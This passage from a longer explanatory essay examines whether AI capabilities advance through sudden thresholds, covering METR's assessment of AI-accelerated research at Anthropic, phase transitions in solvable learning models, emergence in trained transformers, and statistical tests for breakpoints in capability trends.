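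Anthropic staff gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal Slack polls. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Even if tenfold is right, it doesn't show that the return is above one. AI's contribution can also grow because Anthropic hires more people and buys more computers, or because AI takes over a larger share of the work, though that share can't grow further once AI does everything. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff saw signs that this might come soon.

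Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration, which the company meets if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress or if it expects AI to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. A doubling in speed is a reasonable trigger for more caution, but it does not imply that progress would continue without human researchers.

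A direct test would hold human labour and hardware fixed and measure whether the growth rate of software efficiency still rises. No company has published such a test. A single year of ordinary data is a poor substitute because the difference to be detected is small relative to the uncertainty in current estimates. In the growth model, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 give results that differ by only about 10% after one year, while METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.

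## Phase transitions in solvable models of learning

Physicists and mathematicians can calculate how the error of some very small neural networks depends on the amount of training data. In several of these networks, the error changes abruptly as the amount of data increases, and the calculations show why. Nobody can write down equations that predict how fast an AI laboratory will improve its models.

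### A student and a teacher

Most of this work uses two networks of the same design. A "teacher" with fixed weights labels a set of random examples, and a "student" has to infer those weights from the labelled examples. The simplest design is the perceptron, which multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight, so a student with 1,000 weights and 2,000 examples has α = 2.

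If every weight is either +1 or −1, the order parameter is the overlap R, the average product of matching student and teacher weights. It is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. On a new random example, the two networks disagree with probability

ε = arccos(R)/π,

which is 50% at R = 0 and zero at R = 1.

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, explains the easiest case, in which training is very noisy. Suppose training ends at a given setting of the weights with probability proportional to e^(−β × number of training errors), where β is small. Only a very large number of examples can offset this much noise, and with so many examples the number of errors stays close to its expected value, αNε. The number of settings with overlap R is about e^(N·S(R)), where

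S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

S falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's own setting is left. Multiplying the number of settings by the probability of each one shows that overlap R has probability proportional to e^(−N·F(R)), with

F(R) = βα·arccos(R)/π − S(R).

A large student therefore ends up at the lowest point of F. F always has one minimum at R = 1, where it is zero, and the table tracks the other minimum.

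| βα | Error at the imperfect minimum | F at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | −0.24 |
| 1.5 | 33% | −0.06 |
| 1.7 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 24% | 0.08 |
| 2.1 | No such minimum | – |

Near βα = 1.7 the two minima are equally deep, and the error jumps from 30% to zero. With β = 0.01 and 1,000 weights, the jump occurs at about 170,000 examples. The imperfect minimum remains until βα = 2.08, so a student can stay in it well past the transition, which produces hysteresis.

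The student can't approach perfection gradually because even one wrong weight makes a setting of the weights far less likely than the teacher's. With 10,000 weights and βα = 1.7, one wrong weight raises the error from zero to 0.6%, which makes the setting about e^108 times less likely. Only 10,000 settings have exactly one wrong weight, far too few to compensate.

If the weights can take any value and only the length of the weight vector is fixed, ε declines smoothly as βα increases. S is then ½ ln(1 − R²), apart from a constant. This falls without limit as R approaches 1, so exact agreement never minimizes F. Setting the slope of F to zero gives ε = (1/π)·arctan(π/(βα)), which is 34% at βα = 1.7, 10% at 10 and 1% at 100.

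### When the examples determine the answer

Now suppose that training has no noise and the student must fit every example. With weights of ±1, two arguments bound the amount of data needed to identify the teacher. Each label carries at most one bit of information and the teacher's weights contain N bits, so α must be at least 1. A student that disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of inputs fits all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying this probability by the number of such students gives the expected number of wrong students that fit. That number tends to zero once α exceeds about 1.45, which gives an upper bound.

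The true threshold is lower, because rare sets of examples inflate the average, as they did for random 3-SAT. Physicists located it around 1990 using the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the resulting formula in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019). Just below the threshold, a typical student that fits all the examples still errs on about 26% of new ones. Just above it, essentially only the teacher's weights fit, and the error is zero. With Gaussian weights, the same theory shows the error declining smoothly, with no transition.

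Published values of the threshold differ slightly. Barbier and colleagues give 1.249, while Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, gives 1.245 for the same model. The proven formula evaluates to 1.2447, so 1.245 is the better figure. For a student with 1,000 weights, the difference is four examples.

Having enough data to determine the weights doesn't make them easy to find. The best efficient method Barbier and colleagues know of is generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), which keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight and repeatedly revises both to fit the labels better. In a large network, its possible stopping points are the stationary points of the same function that determines the best achievable error. GAMP starts with no information about the teacher, so it gets stuck at the imperfect solution while that solution is locally stable, up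 to α = 1.493. This threshold is the noiseless counterpart of the 2.08 in the previous model.

A student with 1,000 weights, given between 1,245 and 1,493 examples, has enough information to identify the teacher. An exhaustive search of all 2^1000 weight settings would succeed, but GAMP fails. Barbier and colleagues tend to think that no efficient algorithm can do better, although in 2019 they called this a formidable open question. XORSAT is a reason for caution, because Gaussian elimination solves it easily even where methods based on local changes get stuck.

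### A theory of grokking

In grokking, a network that has already memorised its training examples suddenly improves on new examples after a delay. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in networks trained on simple arithmetic. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains part of it with a theory of networks that have one hidden layer of units between input and output.

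In their first model, the target is a linear function of the input plus a smaller cubic function along the same direction. The network learns the linear part easily and the cubic part suddenly. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's incoming weights and the target's direction. At first, every unit's overlap fluctuates around zero. As the data increase or the noise falls, new minima develop near overlaps of +1 and −1. When these become as deep as the minimum at zero, some units move into them and specialise in the target.

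Rubin and colleagues compare this stage to vapour being slowly compressed in a container. Droplets form and relieve the pressure, so the vapour doesn't all condense at once. In the network, each unit that specialises reduces the remaining error, which makes specialising less advantageous for the other units. The minima therefore stay about equally deep while the specialised share grows, and the output of the whole network changes continuously even though each unit jumps. In their second model, which learns addition modulo 401, the error falls steeply but without a jump, shrinking by 30% over this stage as the noise variance drops from 0.227 to 0.175.

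To test the theory, they trained 200 copies of the first network at each of several sizes. The smallest had 700 hidden units and 150 inputs, and was trained on 3,000 examples. The cubic part began to appear at a noise variance near 0.18. The onset sharpened as they enlarged the network and the dataset together, which is good evidence for a transition.

The theory is weaker evidence about grokking as people usually observe it. It explains why a useful feature can appear suddenly, but not why it appears long after memorisation, because it describes networks after training has settled. It also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between memorised and new examples. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and show that similar feature learning occurs in networks with a finite dataset, where the difference exists.

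### Copying with attention

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. For each position, attention calculates how much weight to give every other position. In June 2026 Lavie and colleagues published a theory of how one attention layer learns to copy the previous token. This copying is the first half of an "induction head", a circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns. In the paper's main example, the control parameter is the number of training sequences, each made of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five.

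The theory describes the learned attention with two order parameters. One measures how strongly the layer attends to all positions equally, and the other measures how strongly it attends to the previous token. The theory finds the most probable values of both by balancing how well an attention pattern fits the data against how large the network's weights must be to produce it.

Standard transformers use softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. The two order parameters then reduce to one, because any attention not devoted to copying is spread evenly. If a share s goes to copying, the previous token's score must exceed the others by

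ln[(1 + 24s)/(1 − s)].

This gap is 1.3 at s = 10%, 2.0 at 20% and 2.9 at 40%. The penalty for producing the pattern grows as the square of the gap, so each doubling of s roughly doubles the penalty. In linear attention, which has no softmax, doubling the strength of copying quadruples the penalty. With softmax, the penalty therefore rises more slowly as copying gets stronger, which allows a second minimum to form at strong copying while the first still exists.

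With softmax, the two minima become equally deep at about 300 training sequences. As the amount of data passes this point, the best solution undergoes a first-order transition, jumping from nearly uniform attention to copying, and the loss drops abruptly.

Linear attention learns in two stages as the number of sequences grows. The theory predicts a continuous transition at about 23 sequences, where uniform attention starts to grow from zero. Trained networks did not use attention with 20 sequences and attended evenly to every token with 100. Copying begins to take over at about 322 sequences in the theory, and the pattern is sharp by 800. This second change is a crossover, meaning that it is fast but would stay smooth even in an infinite system. Once the first transition has broken the symmetry between positive and negative attention, a little copying is already present and can grow without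 breaking another symmetry.

Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions on ten networks at each of 14 amounts of data. They first trained the networks with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and then sampled weights with a noisy procedure designed to match the theory's probabilities. Both sets of results closely matched the predicted order parameters. The location of the transition also matched the predictions when they varied the sequence length and the vocabulary.

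The two checks are not fully independent, because the sampling started from Adam's solutions. Long enough sampling would remove the influence of the starting point, but a sampler that mixes slowly might not. With linear attention, the researchers also excluded Adam runs that got stuck in a worse minimum. The softmax result is stronger, since all of those runs reached the best minimum without selection. However, the main experiment tested only four values around the jump (250, 275, 300 and 400 sequences), which is too few to distinguish a discontinuity from a continuous change within a narrow window. Measuring how the window narrows in larger systems would be a better test.

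### From equilibrium to training

An equilibrium theory describes the state that training would reach with unlimited time and some noise. In the first perceptron model, the ridge between the two minima of F is about 0.055 high at the transition. The time needed to cross it by chance therefore grows roughly as e^(0.055N), a factor of about 250 for 100 weights and 10²⁴ for 1,000. In practice, a large student could stay in the imperfect minimum until that minimum disappears, at which point the student's error would still be about 19%. Lavie and colleagues similarly note that, in their own theory, a network can stay stuck in a minimum that the equilibrium calculation rules out if the noise vanishes before training finishes.

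Training can also find solutions that an equilibrium calculation misses. For the noiseless perceptron with ±1 weights, Scardecchia lists four algorithms that succeed outside a range of roughly α = 1.0 to 1.5, even though typical solutions are isolated from one another, which suggests they should be hard to find. The algorithms instead find rare, dense clusters of solutions, which make fewer errors on new examples than typical solutions do. These solutions are such a small share of the total that they barely affect an average over all solutions.

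The other assumptions also limit how much carries over to large models. Lavie and colleagues assume the network is much wider than its sequences are long. Their test used a width of 10,000 for 25 tokens, whereas current language models often read texts longer than their layers are wide. The tokens were random and independent, and the training data gave the correct answer at every position. Perfect recovery in the perceptron typically requires labels without noise, so errors in the data would prevent a jump to exactly zero, though not necessarily a smaller jump. Each model also learns a single task. When a language model learns many tasks, their separate transitions might not show in its average loss, just as sudden drops on individual tokens don't.

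The attention result is still the most relevant to practice, because it concerns a component real transformers use and a skill they learn. The perceptron's jump depends on restricting the weights to two values, which standard training doesn't do.

### Warning signs

In the noisy perceptron, the error declines before the jump, but the decline does not indicate that a jump is coming. Fluctuations in the overlap depend on the curvature of F at the imperfect minimum, which falls only from 1 with no data to 0.93 at βα = 1.7, so their variance rises by just 8%. If the student stays in the imperfect state beyond that point, the curvature falls to zero at βα = 2.08. Clear warnings therefore appear only after the perfect state has become more probable than the imperfect one.

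Barbier and colleagues analyse a rule for which the student improves even less before becoming perfect. The teacher labels each example by whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. With ±1 weights and a cutoff that splits the examples evenly, the best possible student does no better than guessing until α = 1, then makes no errors. Improvement before the jump to perfect performance depends on the algorithm as well as the task. GAMP needs more examples than the best possible student. It starts to beat guessing at α = 1.36 and becomes perfect only above 1.566.

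Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outliers among a network's hidden units, since a few may align with the target by chance before the transition. The 200 smallest networks in their test had 140,000 hidden units in total, enough to reveal rare cases. But the theory predicts that such outliers become exponentially rarer as the number of inputs grows, so they could be hardest to detect in the networks with the sharpest transitions.

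For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues predict growing fluctuations before the first transition, and the crossover is gradual, so copying is visible before it is complete. For softmax attention, they predict no such precursor and conclude that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong as a general claim, because their formula predicts the location of the transition from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the training settings. The copying minimum also exists before it becomes the deepest one, so a researcher who knew what to look for could start a network in the copying state and check whether it stays there. The conclusion is more convincing for someone who watches only the loss and doesn't know which skill might appear.

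## Sudden learning in trained transformers

The solvable models mostly describe a network after training has settled. In experiments on transformers, researchers can also track a skill as it forms, or train the same network many times and compare the results.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of sudden learning is the formation of induction heads. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and later the word "Mrs" appears again. One attention head has already copied information about each word to the word after it, the operation that Lavie and colleagues analysed. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to find what followed "Mrs" last time, and raises the probability of "Dursley".

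Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how well it uses the earlier text. The difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Some predictions got worse. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a passage about the Dursleys, the models were more likely than before to expect "Dursley" after "Mrs".

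The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer models can't combine two heads in sequence, and they never gained much from earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots per training run and no removal experiments, so something else that formed at the same time might have contributed.

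The change is abrupt, but its timing is predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads start to form after about

573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of text sequences in each training update and C is the number of tokens per sequence. This gives 46 million tokens for updates of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, and about 820 million for 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. The window that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore depends on how they trained their models. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Individual runs can be forecast as well: Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the earlier head's formation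 to predict the induction head's arrival in 30 small models, about 15% of training ahead.

### Several tasks improving together

Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on an invented language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" or "walk". The entities and properties were divided into ten classes, and an entity could have only properties from its own class. The transformers learned to write sentences, unscramble sentences and write sentences that included given words.

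The networks learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, their ability to match subjects, verbs and objects went from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Soon afterwards, they suddenly improved at unscrambling and building sentences. They took longer to learn to choose valid descriptive properties. Accuracy stayed slightly above 10%, the chance level for ten classes, until around 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30–35%. The researchers estimated that memorising pairs would have given at most 20%, so the networks were probably generalising to pairs they had not seen.

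Lubana and colleagues explain this late improvement using percolation. They treat entities and properties as nodes and link each pair that the transformer has seen together. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the transformer can infer that a lawyer may have other properties it has seen only with "man". Once the links within a class form a giant cluster, such inferences can reach most of the class.

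Suppose a class has E entities and K properties, and each entity-property pair is linked with probability p. An entity then has pK properties on average, and each of those leads to about pE entities, so two steps along the links reach about p²EK entities. A giant cluster forms when this number exceeds one. The threshold is therefore p = 1/√(EK), or about √(EK) links. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. If training reveals new linked pairs at a steady rate, four times as many properties should double the number of training steps before the transition.

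The researchers tested this by changing the number of descriptive properties, K. The transition for choosing valid properties shifted as √K, as predicted, even with twice as many entities. The transition for unscrambling sentences that used these properties shifted as K^1.5, so four times as many properties meant an eightfold delay. With twice as many entities, that exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these larger exponents.

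The percolation model therefore works for the ability it describes most directly, but not for a task that builds on that ability. It also predicts a continuous transition, because a giant cluster grows from zero. That fits the steady rise after 10,000 steps, but not the abrupt improvement in matching subjects, verbs and objects at 1,000 steps.

### Learning small skills one by one

In the percolation account, many pieces of knowledge join into one structure, and several tasks that depend on it can improve together. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a network learns many separate skills, each one abruptly, starting with those it needs most often.

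Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), for some positive α. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, the total frequency of the remaining skills is approximately proportional to n^−α. If each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, the average loss falls towards its minimum as a smooth power law in n, even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

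Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 subtasks, each of which required a network to decide whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They set α to 0.4, which made the 100th subtask about 630 times rarer than the first. Each subtask's loss dropped suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern in individual tokens.

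The model fits real text less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia language models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became much easier to predict at one particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, and the losses did not divide into two groups. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because enough skills could account for any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

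### The same network, trained hundreds of times

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one trained model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) instead trained hundreds of networks at each size. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

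In the main experiment, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers varied network size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one from networks that could handle the longer numbers and one from networks that mostly failed.

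As networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average changed more gradually. The share of networks scoring above 20% also rose gradually, except for a large increase between two and three layers. With 200 runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of only about 3.5 percentage points.

Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, and its values still formed two clusters. A change of scale alone can produce two peaks, as the discussion of catastrophe models showed, but that explanation is less likely here because the peaks appear in both accuracy and loss.

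A more realistic test used Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, with its final attention layer and output layer replaced with random weights. This was done 80 times for each setting, and each resulting model was then trained further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

| Model size | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
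|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | Around 25% or above in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or above in all runs |

Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not giving answers in the required format. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that relearned the format from those that didn't. With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's loss on the test also had more than one peak across random seeds (p < 0.001 against a single peak). The ordinary training loss had only one peak, so random seeds don't split every measure this way.

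In an experiment on grammar, the scores of larger networks were more sharply divided. Researchers trained 80 networks per setting to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler but wrong one. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

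### What this changes in the emergence dispute

In a hypothetical example, the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Models that learn the skill score 90% on a test, and the others score zero. The average score over many runs rises evenly from 9% to 81%. A researcher who trains only one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from zero to 90%, which could come at any size from the second to the fifth. In most of the remaining cases, the skill would appear and then disappear at a larger size.

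A scoring rule can produce a jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, but here two distinct groups of models remained under a smoother score. Wei and colleagues are right that some models have an ability that others lack, though the size at which it appears in a single series of models may depend partly on chance.

Zhao and colleagues did find a sharper threshold, at a smaller network size than the visible breakthrough. In the addition task, highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. At that point, the scores split into two clusters abruptly rather than gradually. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity needed to learn the skill. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, after success had become more likely.

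A small set of runs can easily miss this minimum. If 10% of networks succeed at a given size, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

A larger network isn't always more likely to learn a task. In networks trained to count upwards from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the researchers added attention heads. The successful networks improved throughout, but the average fell at first because fewer networks succeeded. A drop in a benchmark score could therefore mean that fewer models are succeeding, even if those that do succeed are improving.

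### Inside a jump

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary pretraining, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The skill appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct token rose abruptly, so a pass mark applied to a gradually rising score can't explain the sudden change.

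The team then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the same model just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. However, the main experiments tested each skill with a single prompt, and they used the heads that had the largest effect on that same prompt. Most of the saved models were also 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

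Other experiments have found gradual changes before a jump. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that attention moves steadily towards the correct pattern while the loss is still flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), useful internal features build up before a network suddenly masters a task. The networks saw each training example only once, so they weren't moving from memorisation to generalisation, as networks do in grokking.

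### How far the results extend

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a broader claim from weaker evidence. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. At around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics of the generated text shifted, including the average length of correctly spelled words, which rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. They treat the agreement between these statistics as evidence of a phase transition, but all of them come from the same text and would probably change together as the model learned to spell. The paper also describes epoch 300 as still approaching the transition, although the statistics shifted earlier. Because they trained only one size of model, the experiment can't show whether the change sharpens as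 models grow, and they leave that test to future work.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments are much stronger, but the results may not carry over to the largest models. The addition and counting networks were tiny, and the 80 versions of Qwen2.5 all started from the same pretrained model, apart from the replaced layers. The Qwen2.5 results therefore show how reliably a partly erased model relearns a skill, which may differ from how often full pretraining produces it.

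Seeds also seem to matter less for overall performance than for particular skills. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable, with some exceptions. Even for particular skills, the seed may matter mainly near the limit of what a model can learn, since every 160- and 410-million-parameter model in the Pythia experiment learned to continue the repeated digits. None of these experiments tested the skills near that limit in a frontier model, which would be its newest and hardest ones.

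## Telling a threshold from a steep trend in capability data

Few people outside AI companies can train the same network hundreds of times. They usually have one score per released model, plotted against its release date or training compute. If recent scores look higher than the old trend, three explanations are possible. The level may have jumped, with progress then continuing at its old rate. The slope may have changed, so that progress is faster from that point on. Or the scores may follow a smooth curve that was bending upward all along, without a break at any point.

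The table shows an index that rises by 8 points a year until year 2, when its slope changes. The last column gives the parabola that most closely follows this change over the first four years.

| Year | Jump of 7 points | Slope rises from 8 to 15 | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 2 (just after the change) | 23 | 16 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 31 | 31 | 30.1 |
| 4 | 39 | 46 | 46.9 |
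| 6 | 55 | 76 | 90.9 |

The jump and the change of slope give the same score at year 3 but are 21 points apart by year 6. The parabola stays within 0.9 points of the change of slope for the first four years, but the gap is 15 points at year 6. Forecasters therefore need to tell these curves apart when the data are barely sufficient to do so.

Even a clear jump in a graph of scores against time wouldn't establish a tipping point or a phase transition, because one unusually large training budget could produce the same jump.

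### Searching for a breakpoint

Segmented regression fits straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. For a given τ, ordinary least squares finds the best a, b and c. The analyst repeats this for many values of τ and keeps the τ with the smallest sum of squared errors. To allow a jump in level as well, the analyst adds a term that is zero before τ and constant after it.

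A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n,

where n is the number of data points, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. Lower is better. A related criterion, AIC, charges 2 per parameter instead of ln n.

The research group Epoch AI applied this method to its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, using a technique from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. The analysis used the 17 models that set a record on release between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate breakpoints, 8 April 2024 fitted best, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

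| Curve | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Parabola | 46.1 | 48.6 |

Epoch AI compared only the straight line and the two segments, and left smooth acceleration for later work. The last row comes from fitting a parabola to the same 17 points. A BIC difference of D corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2), so the odds favor the two segments over the straight line by between 5 and 6 to 1, but over the parabola by only about 2 to 1. This is reasonable evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it did so on a particular date.

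### Why the search spoils the usual test

The 17 points also seem to pass an ordinary significance test. If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, a straight trend with random scatter would produce such a large change of slope there only about 0.7% of the time. But the computer picked that date afterwards because it gave the largest improvement, and the best of many tests will often look impressive by chance.

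Standard theory assumes that every parameter has a true value, so it does not apply here, because the breakpoint has no true value if there is no break. The statistician Robert Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to test for a break at an unknown date. His sup-F test calculates the usual F statistic at every candidate date and compares the largest with the distribution of that maximum when there is no break. For one parameter that might shift anywhere in the middle 70% of a long series, the largest F must exceed about 8.7 to keep false alarms at 5%. Using the ordinary cut-off of 3.8 would give a false alarm about a third of the time.

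Those cut-offs assume a long series without a trend, so they don't apply to 17 points on a rising line. The analyst could instead simulate thousands of straight trends with the same scatter, run the full search on each, and count how often the improvement matches or exceeds the real one.

BIC has a similar weakness, because it treats the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter. Counting the breakpoint as two parameters would cut the two-segment fit's advantage over the straight line from 3.4 to 0.6, and counting it as three would reverse the result. Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the two-segment fit had the better BIC in about 80% of the resamples. This shows that the preference doesn't depend on one or two models, but not how often a straight trend would produce the same preference.

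The date of the break is uncertain. In the resampling, the 90% range for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Results are no more precise for METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI put the break in that series in October 2024, with a 40% acceleration. Refitting thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the record-setting models, gives a median breakpoint of late April 2024. Half of those breakpoints fall between late February and early May, but one in twenty falls at the start of 2023 or earlier. The dates vary too much to show which change in training methods was responsible.

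### When the models are too far apart

A gap between models can hide a smooth curve. Suppose a test score follows a logistic curve in log compute, rising from 10% to 90% as compute grows 3.2-fold, or half an order of magnitude. Suppose also that the available models are a full order of magnitude apart in compute, and that the curve's midpoint lies halfway between two of them.

The log-odds of a correct answer rise by ln 81 across the window. Each model is half an order of magnitude from the midpoint, so its log-odds are ln 81 from zero. The smaller model therefore answers 1.2% of questions correctly and the larger one 98.8%. On a 200-question test, both scores have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and a typical result would be 2 correct answers for the smaller model and 198 for the larger.

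A step from 1% to 99% would produce the same result. A single correct answer from the smaller model would rule out a perfect step from 0% to 100%, but lucky guesses and errors in the answer key produce a few stray results whether or not there is a threshold. A longer test wouldn't help much. With 20,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.08 percentage points, but a step from 1.2% to 98.8% still fits the data.

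These data do set an upper limit on the width. If the midpoint is halfway between the models, a window much wider than two thirds of an order of magnitude would imply that the smaller model should have given more correct answers than it gave. Any narrower window is possible, including one of zero width. The width affects how much time people have to notice the change and respond. If compute quadruples every year, crossing the half-order window takes ten months.

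Testing one more model at the midpoint would distinguish a logistic curve from a step. The model would score about 50% under the logistic, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and about 1% or 99% under a step. Nobody knows the midpoint beforehand, so researchers would need to test several models between the original two.

### A curve that has not bent yet

A different problem arises when all the data come from the early part of an S-curve. Far below its midpoint x₀, a logistic with ceiling A and steepness k is approximately

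y ≈ A·e^(−k·x₀)·e^(kx).

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product A·e^(−k·x₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/k leaves that product unchanged, so early data can't distinguish the two curves. The table shows this for k = 1.

| x | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 5.0 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
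| 4 | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 47.6% | 90.9% |

At x = 4, the difference of 2.1 points is smaller than the standard error on a 200-question test. The curves separate clearly only near the inflection of the lower one, and they would separate even later if k were also allowed to vary. By contrast, when Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the ceiling of a reinforcement-learning run, the curve had already begun to flatten.

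A benchmark's maximum score is usually known, which makes it easier to tell a threshold from a steep trend. An index of general capability has no known maximum, so its early rise might belong to an S-curve, an exponential or something faster. These curves agree closely until the S-curve starts to bend.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, improved on the breakpoint analysis by judging curves on data they had not seen. It used four measures of progress:

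| Measure | What it covers | Forecasts begin | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Length of tasks, mostly in software | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several sets of competition and research-style problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning code, with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

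The eight candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional breakpoint chosen by BIC, and five smooth curves. The smooth curves were a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the slowest of the five, a curve that accelerates only logarithmically. "Reasoning" models here are those that write out a long chain of working before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024.

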